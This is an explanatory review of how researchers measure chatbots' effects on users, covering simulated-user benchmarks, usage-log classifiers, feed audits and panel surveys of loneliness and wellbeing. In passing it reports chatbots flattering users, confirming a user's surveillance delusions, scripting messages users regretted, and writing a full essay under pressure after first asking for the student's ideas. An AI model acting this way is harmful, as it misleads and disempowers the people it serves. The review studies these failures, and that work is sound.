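1. A language model writes three scenarios for the measure and adapts each for a teenager and an adult. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the chatbot to choose.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays the user for up to six turns. It has secret instructions to provoke a failure, and at set points it has to make particular moves. In its third message, the learner might stress that enrolment is about to close.
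3. A third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the conversation and judges whether the behaviour occurred. The chatbot passes if it showed a desirable behaviour or avoided an undesirable one. In the example, it would have to invite the learner to weigh up the options, and comparing the courses itself would not be enough.

This produced 4,854 conversations for each of ten chatbots. On average, they showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable one in 53.1%. They differed most in avoiding undesirable behaviour, where GPT-5.6 Terra passed 68.4% of the tests and DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 29.8%. They did worst on learning and skill development, showing desirable behaviour in 45.9% of conversations and avoiding undesirable behaviour in only 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an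 outline. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas, but wrote the whole essay under pressure. It later refused to invent citations.

The simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail, so these percentages do not measure how often chatbots fail in everyday use. Experts on the team reviewed a sample of 86 conversations and judged that 71% put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot and 81% were somewhat or very realistic.

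The researchers also checked the scoring by having GPT-5.6 Luna judge the same 240 conversations three times. It gave the same verdict all three times in 82.5% of them. A panel of 19 outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the measures, and their majority verdict matched the model's in 83.3% of cases. But the experts often disagreed with each other. On four measures that several experts had rated, pairs of experts agreed 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the measure. The experts considered the example conversations an adequate test of the behaviour in 20 of 33 assessments, and were unsure in most of the others.

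In the benchmark on intruding on users' planning, all ten chatbots failed every test of undesirable behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to re-examine its scoring before attributing the failures to the chatbots. GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge, was also one of the chatbots being judged. It came second on both kinds of measure, behind GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model. Repeating the scoring with a judge from another company would be a useful check for bias, though these results do not show that there was any.

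None of these checks shows that a better score leads to better outcomes. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their conversations are too short to capture processes such as growing dependence or the loss of a skill. In the essay example, writing the essay counts as a failure because students may learn less when a chatbot does their work. But whether this student would have learned less depends partly on what they would have done otherwise.

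### Testing the stand-ins themselves

To be useful for predicting outcomes, a stand-in must produce scores that predict them for people and models its designers did not use to tune it. A simulator tuned on one group can learn that group's quirks, and a developer would mostly use the stand-in on a new model whose effects nobody has measured yet. Several studies have tested parts of this requirement.

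In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people questions from a standard multiple-choice benchmark and had them work out the answers with a chatbot. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When people used the models, the difference shrank to between 5 and 9 points, depending on whether they had first tried the question themselves. A company comparing the models by benchmark would have greatly overestimated how much its users would gain from the better one.

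The researchers then trained a simulator on people's conversations about 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. A correlation of 1 would mean the simulator perfectly tracked which questions people got right more often.

| Method of prediction | Correlation for GPT-4o | Correlation for Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering alone, in its own words | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator before training on real conversations | 0.41 | 0.39 |
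| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator failed to reproduce people's mistakes, which made the chatbots look too helpful. Training improved it considerably, but for Llama-3.1-8b it was still only slightly better than testing the chatbot alone. The final test used new questions but the same chatbots and participant pool, so it did not show whether the simulator would work for another model.

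Simulators may be better at comparing products than at predicting individuals. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them. They also created a simulated counterpart for each person, based on that person's background, values and stated preferences. The simulated users had their own conversations with the chatbots and collectively ranked them in the same order as the real people did. This is a small test, because four chatbots can be ordered in only 24 ways. On a given topic, a simulated user chose the same favourite as its human counterpart 32.3% of the time, against 25% by chance. The favourite in a person's ranking matched the favourite in that person's ratings of the same conversations 68.8% of the time.

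People tended to prefer chatbots that acted like a friend, even after the researchers controlled for other traits, but simulated users did not. This difference matters especially for emotional effects, because a company that relied on simulated users might underestimate how attractive a companion-like chatbot would be. Sycophancy appealed to both real and simulated users. A simulator that accurately predicted people's preferences would therefore favor flattery too, and a chatbot could score well on it while being bad for people.

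Results for immediate reactions are more encouraging. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used simulated conversations to measure 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy. In a separate study of 1,101 people, these behaviours predicted how human-like users found a chatbot. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments, with correlations of about 0.85 to 0.94 between the predicted and actual effects. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on unpublished experiments, a useful precaution because a model might remember published results from its training data.

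A high correlation between simulated and human results doesn't show that the simulator gets the size of effects right. If it doubled every effect, the correlation would still be perfect. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) cites work in which simulations predicted the direction of an effect but not its strength. This is a serious weakness when the question is whether a chatbot makes people slightly or severely lonelier.

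All of these studies predicted outcomes that researchers could measure within a session: correct answers, preferences, impressions or survey responses. None predicted how people would fare after months of use. To test whether ImpactBench scores predict longer-term outcomes, researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots with very different scores and measure their loneliness or unaided skills several months later. They would need quite a few chatbots, because with only ten, the correlation between scores and outcomes would have to exceed about 0.63 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, even if the researchers measured each chatbot's effects perfectly.

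### A proposal for measuring usefulness over time

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a way to combine stand-ins with measurements of real users. They illustrate it with an imaginary company that is deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers an AI coding assistant. The seller reports that the assistant passes 89% of a set of programming tests and that engineers finish tasks 32% faster with it. The proposal has four stages:

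1. The company lists everyone the assistant affects and what each group wants. Junior engineers, for example, need to learn the job as well as finish their tasks.
2. It chooses a measure for each goal. For learning, this might be what junior engineers can do without help.
3. It writes down how the assistant could change these abilities over time. Junior engineers might lose skills or never acquire them.
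4. It compares people working alone, the assistant working alone and the two together, follows the engineers over time and reports results for each group.

In the example, the assistant's overall effect is +0.4 for senior engineers and −0.3 for junior ones. If four-fifths of the engineers were senior, the average would be +0.26. A company that looked only at the average would miss the harm to the junior engineers.

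Following every group for a year would be expensive, so Mondal and Bhardwaj would also use simulated users to predict slow changes such as the loss of skill. They accept that a simulator might share the blind spots of the system it is testing. They would therefore first calibrate it against data from real use, collected under a plan that the company has published in advance, and would never let simulated results alone justify a release.

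This division of labour is sensible, but the proposal is untested and the numbers in the example are invented. The first simulator would also need long-term data from real users, which is scarce. A simulator calibrated on one assistant might be inaccurate for the next, so the company would have to keep following some real users for as long as it kept changing the product.

### The case for using stand-ins anyway

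Speed is a strong argument for stand-ins. A developer may want to compare dozens of versions of a model before releasing one, and studies of people are too slow for that. Cost is a weaker argument, at least for short tests. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected their data in under eight weeks. At the same rate per response, paying people to hold all 4,854 conversations that ImpactBench uses for each chatbot would cost about £6,000, though staff time would add a lot. Following people for a year is far more expensive, so a reliable simulator would save the most money there.

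The best argument for testing with simulated users is that they cannot get hurt. Researchers could not ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that they expected to give dangerous replies, but they can test how it responds to a simulated one. They can also repeat the conversation hundreds of times to look for rare failures.

A stand-in test can be worth using even if it doesn't predict outcomes. ImpactBench checks whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to keep secrets from their parents, and a company could reasonably fix that behaviour without waiting for evidence of long-term harm. A simple test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 might have spared users several days of it. In such cases a failed test is itself a good reason to act, though a pass is much weaker evidence that users will be all right.

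## What usage logs show, and what they miss

Unlike simulated conversations, usage logs come from real people, and they cover far more people than any trial. More than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so a habit of one user in a thousand would appear in the records of a million people.

### How companies analyse conversations without reading them

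Usage logs are too large for people to read in full, and few users would want a stranger reading their conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that searches ChatGPT messages for disturbing content and cannot keep up. For research, companies mostly use language models to read the logs.

One method is classification, in which a researcher writes a question, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name like "honey", and a model labels each conversation yes, no or unsure. The researcher then counts the labels. This works only for things that someone has thought to ask about. Clustering groups similar conversations without such a question, so it can reveal uses that nobody expected.

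Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic's system of that name clusters conversations with its chatbot, Claude:

1. A model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each topic description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups the ones that lie close together.
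3. Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing assistance down to thousands of narrow ones. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

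The minimum number of accounts matters because one person might have 60 conversations about the same divorce. But minimum sizes also hide rare problems. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, uses a threshold of 50 conversations as an example. At that threshold, a new kind of harm found in 20 conversations would disappear from the results or merge into a broader cluster.

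To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can sort conversations by subject. Judging whether someone is becoming dependent on a chatbot is harder, so researchers need to compare a model's ratings of dependence with those of people who have read the same conversations.

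### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab wrote 25 classifiers to study people who talked to ChatGPT aloud through its Advanced Voice Mode. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence or concerns about self-worth. Narrower ones look for specific behaviour, such as a user seeking support, only if a relevant broad classifier finds something. This saves a lot of computing, but it misses any signs that the broad classifiers overlook.

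The researchers compared power users, who on at least one day ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages, with a random sample of people who used the voice mode. The classifiers processed over three million conversations, and power users triggered every classifier more often than the control group did, in some cases more than twice as often. The groups differed less in what they said about themselves in a short survey, which 4,076 people answered. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to.

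Emotional use was heavily concentrated even among power users. The researchers studied about 6,000 of them who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, the majority triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations or not at all, while a few triggered it in more than half. An average would have made it look as if everyone used the chatbot this way a little. Averages of time spent can mislead in the same way. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that average along with OpenAI's statement that fewer than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. The second figure is more useful for finding teenagers at risk, but neither measures how teenagers are doing.

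Phang and colleagues also followed the power users for up to three months. They stored only the classifiers' results, linked to an account identifier, and not the text of the conversations. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group's sloped upwards. A line could be flat even if someone's emotional use had risen sharply and then fallen back. An upward slope might mean that the chatbot was encouraging more emotional use or that the user's marriage was ending. The researchers acknowledge that they knew too little about the users to tell, and they ran a randomised trial alongside this analysis.

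About 400 people both answered the survey and spoke mostly English to ChatGPT. Those who called it a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers detect something users themselves would recognise. But these people had chosen to answer, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

### From a small percentage to a million people

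OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

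The figure for suicidal messages uses a broader definition than the figure for users, because it also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Of 800 million users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. ChatGPT now has a billion weekly users, so the same percentages would give counts of 700,000 and 1.5 million, even though no individual had become more likely to be in distress. OpenAI's May 2026 update on this work, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, gives no new percentages.

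Weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The yearly total would still be 0.15% of users if the same people showed suicidal intent every week, but it would approach 8% if they were different people each week. The first case would suggest a small group in lasting trouble and the second would suggest brief crises among many people, which call for different kinds of help. OpenAI could distinguish the two by following accounts over time, as Phang and colleagues did.

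These numbers don't measure harm done by ChatGPT. OpenAI points out that any large population includes people in distress, and some of them may have turned to the chatbot because they were already unwell.

### Why rare events are hard to count

Suppose that a log contains 100,000 conversations and that 100 of them come from people in a crisis. A classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, so it detects 90% of the true cases. It also has a specificity of 99%, so it correctly ignores 99% of the other conversations. Both figures sound impressive, but most of its flags will be wrong:

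true cases flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

other conversations flagged: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

share of flags that are right: 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

The false alarms outnumber the true ones because almost all conversations are ordinary. Anyone who just counted the flags would conclude that 1.09% of conversations involved a crisis, when the true share is 0.1%.

Researchers who know the classifier's error rates can correct the count:

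true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

= (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001

The correction gives the right answer here, but a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the result greatly. If the real rate were 0.95% and the researchers believed it was 1%, they would estimate the true share at 0.044%, less than half the correct figure. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points, they would need about 150,000 conversations that they knew did not involve a crisis. Having people read that many would defeat much of the purpose of automating the analysis.

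If a second classifier checked the flagged conversations, and it was as accurate as the first and made independent errors, it would keep 81 of the 90 true cases and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the errors would overlap. For example, both classifiers might wrongly flag a novelist's dialogue for a suicidal character.

OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates, and that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough true cases. It did not publish error rates with its percentages, so outsiders cannot correct the percentages for those errors. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, since clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

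How many false alarms a company should accept depends on what it does with the flags. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but alerting that person's family could do real damage.

### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude over eight days in December 2025. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill does not count unless the person needs it to avoid one of these problems, so the study would miss much of the deskilling that worries other researchers.

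A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. The potential for distorting a user's view of reality is rated mild when the assistant fails to correct a mistaken statistic, for example, and severe when it confirms a delusion. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, the larger model also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

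| What might be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Lesser problems were more common. The researchers' detailed analysis of distorted actions drew on 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential, about 0.9% of the sample. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

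The researchers used Clio's methods to cluster descriptions of these conversations. In one cluster, Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof that people were spying on the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In another, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users came back and said that they regretted sending the messages and that "it wasn't me".

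Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, because people may never return to the chatbot to report what happened. But classification errors could also make the figures too high. If the check for harmful actions wrongly flagged 2% of those 13,172 conversations, the errors alone would produce a rate of 0.018%.

The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level of each other, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Another classifier, meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority, often flagged users who did the reverse and made Claude call them "Master". The results are therefore better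 evidence that these patterns exist, and of where they are concentrated, than of exactly how often they occur.

### Rising rates and favourable ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

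The increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months instead of jumping at the release. People were also talking more about personal subjects, but that cannot fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects as well. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations.

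Better models could produce such a rise without any change in the number of disempowering conversations. For example, users might rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 30 are disempowering and 400 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the total falls to 700 and the disempowering share rises from 3% to 4.3%, although the number is still 30. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and do not attribute the trend to any one cause.

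Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy theory has no reason to complain. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret, for example over a message the user had sent.

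These results suggest that thumbs-up ratings would be a poor way to detect disempowering replies, though they don't prove that users preferred those replies, since nobody knows how they would have rated different ones. Companies often train a model to predict which replies people will prefer and use its scores to train their chatbots. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each and selected the one that such a model scored highest. This made little difference to how often the selected reply was disempowering, so training on those scores might not remove the problem.

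### Comparing a feed with what its users want

Researchers who study recommender systems have an advantage because a social media feed shows posts that already exist. They can compare the algorithm's selection with the posts the same user would have seen in another order, then ask the user about both.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one, before the site became X. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Although the algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

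Epstein and colleagues asked whether people's feeds on X matched what they valued in life. They measured each person's values with a standard scale based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They then took posts from two of the person's feeds, including the algorithmic "For You" feed, and scored how well each post fitted those values. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that fitted them.

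The proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which people reply to posts that offend them, and the algorithm counts the replies as interest and shows them more such posts. The effect was stronger for Democrats. According to 404 Media, Epstein does not yet know whether this is because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats argue more with posts they dislike.

Both studies showed, by asking users, that engagement can be a poor measure of what they want. The Claude ratings suggest that asking may work less well for chatbots. People can usually tell that a hostile post is unpleasant, but a flattering reply is pleasant and its harm may become apparent only later. Chatbot researchers also lack an obvious equivalent of the chronological feed, because the alternative reply does not exist until a model generates it.

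Neither audit measured whether users were lonelier, angrier or better informed months later. Giving people feeds that fit their values would not necessarily help them. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the user's stated values, but Epstein warns that it could merely echo the user's tastes.

### What happens outside the log

Usage logs record nothing after the user closes the app. Suppose a user asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship, then thanks it and gives the reply a thumbs up. The log will show that the user was satisfied, but not how they feel a week later. Logs also don't show why someone stopped using a chatbot, who may have recovered, grown bored, switched to a competitor or gone into hospital.

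Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations one at a time to protect privacy, but this can also miss risks that appear only across conversations. OpenAI's update of May 2026 describes requests that look harmless until someone connects them with signs of distress in an earlier conversation. To catch such cases, the company uses short notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. Researchers face the same conflict between privacy and context. Storing verdicts without the conversations, as Phang and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise, though nobody can then check whether a surprising verdict was correct.

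Changes in who uses a product can also look like changes in its effects. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the user base has become more global and more diverse. If new users differ from earlier ones in age, health or willingness to discuss their feelings, the overall rate of distress can rise or fall while each group's rate stays the same. Following a fixed set of accounts avoids this problem, but people who dislike the product or come to harm may leave and drop out of the data.

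Outsiders can do little about any of this without the companies' help. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI led the three large chatbot studies described here and published some results unflattering to their employers. They also released their classification prompts, so other researchers can apply the same tests to other conversations. But outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on the original logs to check the results.

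Companies sometimes share limited information from their usage logs. In August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published tests of how 77 versions of AI models respond to simulated people in a mental health crisis. To make the simulations more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users seek support in such crises. This is a good use of logs, but it depends on what the companies choose to share.

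### Asking users to donate their data

Services such as ChatGPT let users download their conversation history. In data donation, volunteers give researchers a copy of this history, usually after removing anything they want to keep private. The researchers can ask the same people about their loneliness, health or work, and return to them months later. They can also combine records from several companies, which no single provider could do for someone who uses ChatGPT at work and a companion app at night. Researchers study recommender systems in a similar way, using browser extensions that record people's social media feeds.

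Donation gives researchers the outcomes that logs lack, but on a much smaller scale. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% a week, a study with 1,000 donors would include, on average, one or two people who showed suicidal intent in any given week. Raising that average to 100 would take about 67,000 donors. Researchers could instead recruit people who have had bad experiences, for instance through support groups. That could teach researchers a lot about how those experiences developed, but not how common they are.

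The people who donate their conversations may also be unusual. If 2% of users relied heavily on a chatbot for emotional support and were half as likely as everyone else to donate, they would make up only about 1% of donors. If donors deleted their most embarrassing conversations first, the data would miss even more. Tamkin and colleagues found large differences between ordinary use of Claude and two public collections of chatbot conversations. One collection had many requests for image-generation prompts, and the other had more attempts to test what the models could and would do.

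A company could help correct for this, without releasing any conversations, by publishing how its users are distributed by age, country and amount of use. Researchers could then give more weight to the kinds of people who rarely donate their conversations. Weighting would not fix every difference, because people of the same age who use a chatbot equally often may have very different reasons for keeping their conversations private.

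## Surveys that follow the same users for months

Panel surveys measure outcomes that usage logs don't record, and they can help show whether loneliness comes before or after heavier chatbot use. This order is hard to establish, and the surveys published in 2026 do not all agree. The results can depend on how researchers separate lasting differences between people from recent changes in each person, and on how they handle people who stop responding.

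### The cross-lagged panel model

Suppose researchers ask the same people about their loneliness (L) and chatbot use (C) every four months, and convert both to scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The cross-lagged panel model predicts each answer from both of the earlier ones:

L now = a × L before + b × C before + error

C now = c × C before + d × L before + error

Lonely people tend to stay lonely and heavy users tend to remain heavy users, and the coefficients a and c measure this persistence. The coefficient b shows whether heavier users became lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict, and d shows whether lonelier people went on to use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict. If b is 0.1, the model predicts that someone whose use was one standard deviation above average will be 0.1 standard deviations lonelier in the next wave than someone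 with average use who started out equally lonely.

The model compares people who were equally lonely in the earlier wave, which makes it less likely, but still possible, that the result arises simply because lonely people turn to chatbots more.

### Lonely people and lonely months

One answer is an imperfect guide to how lonely a person generally is. Imagine that half the variation in people's answers to each question comes from lasting differences between them, and the other half from temporary ups and downs. People who are generally lonelier also tend to use chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.6 between the lasting parts, but neither loneliness nor chatbot use ever affects the other. Loneliness scores from two waves will then have a correlation of 0.5, and loneliness and use will have a correlation of 0.3, whether they come from the same wave or different ones. The model gives:

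b = (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.16

By the same arithmetic, d is also 0.16. Researchers would conclude that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other, although neither does. The error arises because someone's earlier chatbot use contains information about their general loneliness that a single loneliness score missed.

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) proposed a remedy in *A Critique of the Cross-Lagged Panel Model*. Their version of the model estimates each person's usual levels of loneliness and chatbot use, and applies the two equations only to departures from those levels. The coefficient b then shows whether people who use a chatbot more than usual in one wave are lonelier than usual in the next. In the imaginary example, b would be zero.

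Comparing people with each other can give the opposite answer from comparing the same person at different times. People who take a lot of painkillers have more headaches than people who take few, yet a person's headache usually eases after a painkiller. Similarly, chatbot users could be lonelier than other people and still feel less lonely after using a chatbot.

Separating a person's usual level from temporary changes requires at least three survey waves, and it can miss harm that happened before the survey began. For example, someone who lost touch with friends during their first year with a companion chatbot, and has been equally lonely ever since, would have a high usual level of loneliness and no changes to analyse.

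### A year of chatbot use in four countries

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) looks for links in both directions between social chatbot use and loneliness. In the study, 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, held four months apart (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). They reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the previous four months, whether for company or for advice on life decisions. In each survey, 26% to 30% had done so, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

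The researchers measured loneliness in two ways, with different results:

| Measure | Did more chatbot use predict more loneliness later? | Did more loneliness predict more chatbot use later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | No significant link | Yes |

Hedrih reports a link from isolation to later chatbot use, while Folk and Dunn mention that direction in their abstract only for the broader measure. Either way, the evidence that social use of chatbots makes people lonelier depends on a single question. Answers to one question are noisier because they may vary with a bad week, but they may also pick up a change that a broad, stable measure would show only after a year or more. The researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. A new panel could test the link fairly if its researchers committed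 in advance to using the isolation question.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major events that could have confounded these links, such as moving home or becoming a parent. People who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the results. A slow change such as the onset of depression could still explain them, since people would not necessarily list it as an event.

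### Character.AI users a year later

Companion chatbots might have stronger effects, because people use them mainly for company. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

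Use persisted and tended to deepen. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship and confided in them more a year later. Among the 331 people who were still using Character.AI, the number who mentioned companionship when describing their relationship with chatbots rose from 173 to 217.

The results for wellbeing are less clear. After the researchers accounted for wellbeing at the start, earlier use had no significant direct link with later wellbeing (β = −0.03 for intensity). But people who used the chatbots more at the start also used them more a year later, and heavier use at that point went with lower wellbeing. This indirect link was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each of the three aspects.

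Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbots take time away from other people. In the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (β = about 0.145). Multiplying the two gives the size of this path:

−0.17 × 0.145 ≈ −0.02

Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that reduced contact with other people explains between a quarter and a third of the association between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. The researchers conclude that it is the main explanation, which is a stronger claim than their estimates support. After they accounted for time with other people, a link of −0.06 remained between intensity of chatbot use and wellbeing. This link was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but it is more than twice as large as the part of the association that runs through reduced contact.

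A more serious difficulty is that the chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in this path were all measured in the second survey, so the researchers had to assume their order. Someone whose wellbeing fell during the year might have stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot as a result. With only two waves, the study also could not separate people's usual levels from temporary changes. The proposed path has some experimental support. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT users assigned to a two-week break from AI assistants became less lonely and spent more time socialising.

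By the second survey, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using Character.AI. More intensive users were less likely to have quit. Zhang and colleagues left out the people who had quit when comparing descriptions of relationships with chatbots, but included them in the models of use and wellbeing. The models of use also adjust for selection, to account for unmeasured differences between people whose use the researchers could observe and people whose use they couldn't.

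Including quitters in the analysis and excluding them both have drawbacks. If some people quit because they had made new friends, including them strengthens the link between low chatbot use and high wellbeing, even if the chatbot harmed no one. But excluding quitters would miss the clearest cases of harm if some people quit because the chatbot was making them miserable. Asking people why they quit would help to distinguish the two. Researchers know even less about the 743 people who did not answer the second survey.

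### Deliberate use and amount of use among Claude users

Both studies relied on people's own reports of how much they used chatbots. A company can check these reports against its records, as Anthropic did in *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026). The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026). The questions covered life satisfaction, how capable people felt, how well they knew their own minds, and their relationships. The company also asked how deliberately they used AI, for example whether they could control how often they used it or sometimes used it out of habit.

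| Correlation in March with | Life satisfaction | Felt capability | Self-knowledge | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use of AI | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Amount of use of the Claude.ai app | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

The finding in the second row holds for minutes of use, active days, number of conversations and how long people had been users. People who made heavier use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives and felt slightly more capable. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, adds that income might explain this, since people with higher incomes may be both more satisfied and more able to pay for heavy use.

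The two rows differ partly because of how the data were collected. People reported both their wellbeing and how deliberately they used AI, so anyone who tends to give high scores, or was in a good mood that day, would score well on both. The company's records of minutes and conversations don't have this bias. When the researchers adjusted for the tendency to give high scores, the correlations with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, while the other two weakened.

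The largest correlation may also reflect an overlap between the questions. The self-knowledge questions asked whether people relied on their own judgement when making decisions, and the questions on deliberate use asked whether using AI was a considered choice. A confident decision-maker would probably agree with both, however AI had affected them. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel disconnected may open a chatbot when they could have asked a friend.

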